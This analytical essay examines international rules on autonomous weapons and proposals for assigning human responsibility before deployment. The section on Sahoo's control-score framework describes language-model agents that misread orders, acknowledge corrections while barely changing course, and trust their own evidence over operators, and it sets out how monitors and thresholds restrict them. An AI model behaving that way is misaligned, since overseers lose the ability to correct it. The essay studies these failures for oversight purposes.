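- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, for example through learning during the mission.
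- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

An army could meet nearly all of these requirements before launching the drone. A timer that disarms it would satisfy even the fourth measure, without a radio link.

The draft also lists duties before deployment. States should review the legality of new weapons, and do so again after any modification that significantly affects how they find and attack targets. They should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train the people who will use them. They should also reduce automation bias and unintended bias, including bias in data sets. Automation bias can matter even when a weapon needs nobody's approval to attack, because a planner can trust a target profile too much.

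In the example of the brigade in the valley, the narrow strip and two-hour window would count towards the second measure. But limiting attacks to military objects does not help if the drones mistake the weather station for an enemy radar.

### From the December draft to the September report

The group's chair circulated a full draft report in July and a revised one on 3 September. The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting (UNODA, 2026) lists both drafts and the final report. Officially, the group adopted the report on 4 September, the date that EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives. But the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", and delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

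Human Rights Watch calls the result "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. The main changes were these:

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No making, acquiring or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Included | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
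| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Rules apply to design and development | Included | Included | Removed |
| Law that human control must serve | All applicable international law | All applicable international law | Only the law of armed conflict |

The July draft already lacked the restriction to military objects. It was stronger than the December draft only in including the four technical qualities in the third row, none of which remained by the autumn.

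The chair removed the paragraph banning the making and transfer of unlawful weapons because of a disagreement over its verb. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and several others regretted the removal but were willing to go on without the paragraph.

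The part on responsibility had the same problem. The United Nations transcript of that afternoon shows the US delegation accepting "must" only where it thought the law already imposed a duty. It did not think the law required internal mechanisms to deal with incidents, so it suggested "need to" there. Russia wanted "are encouraged to", both there and for the interfaces, instructions and training. By then the words about investigating and reporting had been removed, and the British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for. A text drafted this way can restate existing duties firmly, but it can hardly add new ones except in weak terms.

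Traceability would have mattered most to investigators. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Pakistan did not see how anyone could ensure accountability without it. Israel and the United States wanted to delete the paragraph. Israel said it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to the law of war. Turkey objected that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns. That is a fair point about predictability, but it is also a reason for traceability, because good records matter most when a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict.

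The central phrase changed too. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged governments to attach the word "human" to both judgment and control, but they settled on "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Sri Lanka was more worried about the words "as feasible", which the draft of 3 September attached to the factors people should consider. It feared that an army could excuse unmonitored attacks by calling monitoring unfeasible in intense combat. This resembles the problem at Minab, where a duty to do what is feasible became easier to meet as the staff shrank.

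In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental" when he presented it the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had some reason to, since governments that disagree on most other matters had accepted a common definition, a requirement of control and human judgment, and a part on responsibility and accountability. Still, most of the text removed in the final weeks would have helped establish who made a mistake before launch.

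### The Red Cross's two additions

In August, the ICRC asked the group to add two rules. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

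The ICRC gives three reasons for the first rule. First, it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, if armies develop them, police forces may use them too, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Third, armed groups, criminals or terrorists could acquire or modify them.

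The second rule exists because a warship is still a military objective an hour after a drone is launched, but a truck or petrol station may not be, and the drone has no good way to detect the change.

In Zaporizhzhia, this rule would have removed the best available defence, that soldiers may have fuelled at the station, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. The first rule would have outlawed the order in the 2024 Ukrainian test if "everything" included people.

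Both rules would put armies at some disadvantage. An enemy soldier in a trench and an ammunition truck are both lawful targets, and an army under heavy jamming may be able to reach them only with autonomous weapons. If these weapons someday distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, a complete ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But the ban would still let armies attack the same targets if a person chose them, and it is much easier to check whether a target profile includes people than whether a commander exercised appropriate judgment. Neither rule appears in the chair's summary of the adopted report. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

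### Who wants a treaty and who does not

Support for a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority.

These governments argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. It added that another round of discussion would not settle the questions left open by the last one.

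Russia told the same meeting that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia is right that existing law already forbids much. For example, attacking a purely civilian petrol station was illegal before drafting began in Geneva. Letting each state define control is harder to defend, because a government that sends drones without antennas over a city could claim that it exercised enough control by choosing the petrol station.

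The United States favours voluntary norms. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the country proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. In the drafting sessions, US delegates insisted that the measures should support compliance with existing law and that the text should not present new duties as old ones. These demands usually weakened the text, though lawyers often raise such concerns in good faith.

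Turkey joined the consensus only after recording a long list of reservations. In its view, the text creates no new obligations, does not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and should not become the basis of a treaty. Turkey also holds that each "must" binds a state only as far as its existing obligations do, which matters because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. It rejected any duty to share source code or training data. Turkish industry has a stake in this because it makes the Kargu-2 drones that a UN panel reported in Libya.

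### The November decision

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened. On Thursday, "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and both had been removed by half past three.

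The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft it, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The members also left open whether it will prohibit anything. Any member can still block a binding version, even though the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

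Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty.

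The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Donald Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" and gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even a written requirement for human involvement would be weak, because the officers who approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds would have met it.

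### Weapons nobody can watch, and companies

The December draft is mostly about limits set before launch, and a weapon without a link to its operator depends entirely on such limits. The objection that the Geneva text has little to offer when nobody can observe a weapon after launch is therefore only partly right. The Ukrainian test of 2024 had a defined area, but it does not meet the draft's limits because the drones had orders to attack everything in that area, not only military objects. Another objection is that the Geneva text does not cover the companies that build these weapons.

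The objection is stronger for what happens afterwards. Without a traceability requirement, the text gives armies no specific duty to keep the launch order and the drone's settings. One recommended safeguard, making a drone destroy itself when its time runs out, endangers fewer people but could make an inquiry harder because it leaves less evidence. The evidence about the July strike in Zaporizhzhia came largely from drone wreckage. A drone that disarms itself and lands would be nearly as safe and would preserve its memory, so a better text would recommend that instead where the risk of enemy capture is acceptable.

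The text does not name companies among those who bear responsibility. Its defenders can answer that weapons treaties normally bind states, which then regulate their own industry, and that "individuals" includes managers and engineers. But in September governments removed the three provisions that came closest to covering suppliers, which dealt with transfer, design and traceable systems. India and Armenia had wanted the text to address diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer, but that remained a subject for later.

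Governments can deal with suppliers before 2028. The UNODA page describes a discussion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute organised during the March session about military procurement, the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together. Without any other country's consent, a defence ministry could write the deleted requirements into its next contract: records that survive the mission, disclosed error rates, and access to the software for investigators. A supplier that broke the contract would be accountable to the ministry.

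## Proposals for assigning responsibility before deployment

A contract can bind a supplier, but it doesn't establish which officer or official is responsible for the other decisions before launch. Several proposals from 2023 to 2026 would assign that responsibility in writing. They differ in what people would have to write down and whether software would enforce it.

### Devitt's advance control directives

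Some military systems act faster than a person can think. Others, such as an uncrewed vessel on a long surveillance voyage, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders think a mission through in advance and sign the result, called an "advance control directive". Before signing, a commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that people could judge each decision at their own pace.

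The directive describes the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It states the commander's goals and accepted level of risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorises. The remaining parts cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep for later review.

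Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments they would not want once they can no longer decide. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors over time. By the same logic, a commander who signed with only partial information is not morally responsible for what follows. But Devitt concedes that plenty of evidence shows care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment, and war is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that armies can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

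Once launched, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions listed for them. It records its actions and sends the record when communications return. If conditions differ from those the planners expected, it records the difference, but Devitt gives no rule for what it should do next. The medical comparison is weakest here. When a patient develops an illness the directive does not mention, doctors can ask a relative whom the patient trusted to decide, but a drone without a radio link cannot consult anyone. Its directive therefore needs a default, such as breaking off the attack.

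### A score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, would keep measuring control after launch. The Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, as Sahoo calls it, is for agents built on language models and similar systems. It lists six ways in which people can lose control of them and gives each a score from 0 to 1:

| Failure | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the officer did not intend | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning |
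| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but barely changes course | (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, at most 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent relies on its own evidence over the operator's judgement | 1 − largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum allowed gap |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | 1 − irreversibility used ÷ budget |
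| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | 1 − time since last check-in ÷ maximum allowed time |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent sets off defensive reactions in the others, until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

The overall score is the lowest of the six:

control quality = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks in more often. Below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they may do little more than hold position, and below 0.2, they return to base or shut down. Software outside the agent enforces the strictest limits by taking away the agent's tools.

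Sahoo divides the work among five kinds of institution:

- Developers build in the logs, confidence reports and check-ins that the scores require.
- Procurement agencies set the thresholds and reject systems that fail. A large correction, such as an order to abort, must have at least 90 per cent of its intended effect, and a moderate one 60 per cent.
- Commanders set the irreversibility budget for each mission, watch the scores and respond to alerts.
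- National regulators set standards, audit the tests and oversee reviews after incidents.
- International bodies set norms, check compliance with treaties and collect anonymised findings.

In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The overall score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target. Three drones accept the data, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and blocks the false source. By minute 45, the score has risen to 0.86.

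The scores in the story are not quite consistent. The irreversibility score had fallen to 0.71, and it cannot rise unless someone enlarges the budget or resets the count. To reach 0.86, the commander would have had to more than double the budget, but the story includes no such change. Sahoo also measures corrections against a target of 1 at the start and end of the mission but against 0.6 in the middle. With a target of 1 throughout, the lowest score would have been 0.4, at the edge of the range in which drones may only hold position. The scores are less objective than they look because they depend heavily on settings that somebody chooses before the mission. A record of responsibility should therefore include those settings and who chose them.

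### Autonomy by function and mission phase

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity, propose setting the degree of autonomy separately for each function, according to the phase and complexity of the mission, rather than calling a whole system autonomous. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data could have more freedom. Designating a target or attacking it would need immediate human evaluation and approval. System architects would be responsible for the basic logic, commanders for the mission's limits, and field supervisors for overriding or halting the system in real time. A continuous archive would record the actions of the system and of everyone in these roles.

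They accept that waiting for a person takes time but think the delay leads to better judgement. By May 2026, their emphasis had shifted. *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) argues that by the time an AI system asks someone to approve a particular strike, it is far too late to exercise control, and that people must shape the system's behaviour continuously.

The later argument exposes a weakness in the earlier one. Lavender classified data, and many of the errors in Gaza began with that classification. An army that gives AI more freedom to classify data and saves its scrutiny for the attack may repeat that arrangement. How much freedom a function should have is better judged by what later steps will accept from it without checking.

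Annett and Giordano also want the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every two to three years. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but in November *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had complied.

### Orders that software enforces

Blycha and colleagues propose tying each AI system to a responsible party more tightly than Devitt does. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would list every AI system in a register, with an entry naming the person or organisation legally responsible for it. Most of the proposal concerns companies and civilian government, but for defence systems the entry would also name an officer. Australian policy already requires an "Accountable Officer" for every military function that uses AI, and a document recording each transfer of that responsibility.

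One proposal would make the mission plan a legal document that software can apply. Planners would write an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with rules. Each rule would state a condition, what the system may or may not do, and what notice it must give. During the mission, a separate program would check each proposed action and allow it, refuse it or refer it elsewhere for a decision. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

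A chip in the weapon would apply the rules when the radio link fails. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains. Four onboard rules still block forbidden manoeuvres, and the drone loses its authority when it reaches limits set in the plan. Two more rules run on a remote system, which checks the drone's records once the link returns.

An attack outside the plan does not go ahead unless an officer allows it, a default that Devitt's directive lacks. But the rules cover only what their writers thought to restrict. If a rule permits attacks on military radars inside a certain strip, the drone's software still determines what counts as a military radar. Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

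### A responsibility record for one mission

The brigade that wants to destroy radars in a valley can serve as a test. Suppose jamming prevents officers from confirming each attack, so the drones will choose among the radars they find. Each of the four prior decisions has one owner, who must record certain facts before launch:

| Prior decision | Owner | What to record | Entry for this mission |
|---|---|---|---|
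| Target selection | Targeting officer | Targets, exclusions, civilian objects that fit the profile | Air-defence radars only; weather radars may fit; none known in the valley |
| Resource allocation | Chief of staff | Staff, hours and data for checking; what remains unchecked | Two analysts, six hours each; 120 of 300 images unread |
| Agent architecture | Procurement manager who accepted the software | Version, test results, known errors, behaviour without a link | Mistook 6 of 40 weather radars for military ones; attacks without confirmation |
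| Release conditions | Brigade commander | Area, time, permitted targets, approvals, facts relied on | Evacuated strip, 2 to 4 a.m.; assumes no civilian radar there |

At ten past three, a drone hits the weather station and kills two technicians on the night shift. Investigators begin with the immediate cause, which is that the software mistook a weather radar for a military one. The procurement manager had disclosed this weakness. The software's error rate was 6 in 40, or 15 per cent, so if four drones search the same strip and err independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. The launch was therefore acceptable only if there was no weather radar in the strip.

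The station was visible in one of the 120 images that nobody had opened. Reviewing them would have taken eight hours at four minutes each, so two more analysts could have finished that evening. The chief of staff recorded that the images had not been reviewed, but told the commander that the review was complete. The deaths became foreseeable when the chief of staff left those images unreviewed, and the chief of staff bears most of the blame. If the commander had known about the unreviewed images, the commander would have been mainly responsible.

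In this mission, Annett and Giordano's original rule would have kept the drones on the ground because nobody could approve the attacks. Under Sahoo's framework, agents that miss a check-in may take only reversible actions, so the jamming might have stopped the attack. With a working link, however, every score could have stayed high, because the drone was following its orders and the operator didn't know about the station either. Blycha and colleagues' rules would have allowed the attack if the rules relied on the drone's classification. The written record would have helped only if somebody had compared the entries before launch. The commander should therefore have to read and sign the other three entries in full, because a summary can leave out a crucial line.

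### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 of the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the valley, each contribution was dangerous mainly because of the others. The error rate of 15 per cent would have been harmless without weather radars, and the unread images would have mattered less if the software could distinguish the two kinds of radar.

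Making one person responsible for each decision solves part of the problem, because each person answers for their own choice and investigators need not divide responsibility for the deaths. Someone must also be responsible for the combined effect of those decisions. Devitt suggests that the higher commander must understand the directive for every system under his or her command and accept ultimate responsibility for using it. She considers making the planning team collectively responsible, and compares this with Australian proposals to make a company liable when its self-driving software causes a crash. She concludes that specific people must be responsible for acts of war, so that other countries can judge whether the acts were appropriate.

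This works for risks that a commander can understand from a few pages, but not for a flaw in the training data that the developer never found. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes assessing each person's responsibility separately, on dimensions such as foreseeability, authority and obligation that are documented before deployment. The weight of each dimension is still an open question. An exact formula may not be necessary, since responsibility need not add up to 100 per cent. A supplier who hides an error and a commander who ignores a warning can both be fully to blame for the same death.

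Sahoo's framework assigns responsibility to institutions, which can make the problem worse. The reviewers of the river mission blame the enemy for the false data and recommend stricter tests for the drone that resisted correction, but they do not say who approved the old threshold. An institution such as the procurement agency can explain its decisions to an inquiry only if a particular official has to appear.

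Victims need not wait for this to be resolved if the state is responsible for the whole operation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes treaty language for cyber weapons that would make a state responsible for harm within the limits it authorised, whether or not a person chose the individual target. Applied to the valley case, this language would make the state responsible for the weather station, because the drone attacked in the permitted area and at the permitted time. But the state could avoid responsibility if the weapon had received a high enough score for human control and then acted outside its limits. The families of people killed by a malfunction might then get nothing, whereas Crootof's later war torts proposal would compensate them.

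### When signing becomes a formality

An officer who has many directives to sign may read none of them. Devitt worries about decisions made as a "box ticking ritual", and the approvals in Gaza show that a review can shrink to seconds. Blycha and colleagues would limit how many decisions a system can refer to people. If too many arrive, the software would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. They admit that an approval given without thought would still count. Their register would record who gave such an approval but would not prevent it.

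*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which the person who authorises an action must have information about the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse the action. An officer who can only sign is in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions he or she could not control, and putting the officer's name in a register makes that worse. The record should therefore show what the officer was free to change and how often he or she has refused. Approval of 300 plans without a single change may reflect excellent planning, but it may also mean that the officer has stopped reading them.

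Someone also has to check the records. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber weapon that can act without approval of each engagement and may affect civilian infrastructure. The body could question the technical reviewers in closed session. A false account is much harder to keep consistent through several rounds of questions than to write in a summary. An agent could finish its attack before the body is notified, so the proposal would serve accountability more than prevention. It would also require new laws. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one of the six could lawfully receive such a notice today.

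Questioning also has a drawback, because owners who expect their records to be used against them have a reason to write as little as possible. A fixed list of required entries helps, since owners can then be questioned about any entry they leave blank, such as "what remains unchecked."

### Situations nobody foresaw

No directive can list everything that might happen in a war, but it doesn't have to, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the details. Blycha and colleagues note that negligence law makes the same distinction. Nobody in the brigade could have predicted which technicians would be on shift, but an error rate of 15 per cent made it obvious that the drones might attack a weather radar.

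Criminal law requires more. Malik and colleagues cite the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, in which the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The International Criminal Court's standard for commanders is broader, but general knowledge that autonomous weapons make mistakes may still not meet it. A signed record would give prosecutors more specific evidence by showing that an officer had been told about a particular weakness before the mission.

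Some events will still be of a kind nobody considered. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose varying human control by weapon and use, but imposing higher levels by default because the behaviour of autonomous weapons is so uncertain. A similar default during the mission would be for the weapon to stop when conditions no longer match the plan. A drone hunting radars would miss a target if it stopped, but if a gun defending a ship against missiles stopped, the crew could die. The commander therefore has to choose the default for each weapon and record the reason.

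Narrow limits of the kind Wood defends reduce the number of surprises but do not eliminate them. Simpson and Müller accept that a death may be nobody's fault if everyone did their part. In that case, the record would show the victim's family why nobody was at fault.

### Evidence that any of these proposals work

There is no direct evidence yet that any of these proposals reduces civilian deaths or leads to fairer judgements afterwards. Devitt reports no trial of advance control directives and says Australia has not committed to the idea. The nearest real-world evidence comes from medicine and is mostly discouraging, although care directives have been somewhat useful for dementia patients and for elderly patients in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic.

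Sahoo's river mission is an illustration, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibrating against real agents. It is also unknown whether commanders could watch six scores while running an operation, or whether enemies would lower the scores to make drones stop. Annett and Giordano's 2025 essay contains no test results. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of their idea that questioning reviewers makes false compliance not worthwhile.

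Blycha and colleagues are closest to producing data. They are running supercomputer simulations that compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the proposed architecture, but they had published no results by November 2026. Even favorable results would come from simulated agents and would not show whether officers read what they sign.

An army could cheaply test whether keeping a responsibility record helps planning staffs and their commanders notice problems. It could give forty staffs the same exercise, with a civilian radar hidden in the satellite images, and have half of them keep a record. It could then count how many staffs in each group found the radar before launch, and how many commanders noticed that some of the images had not been read.
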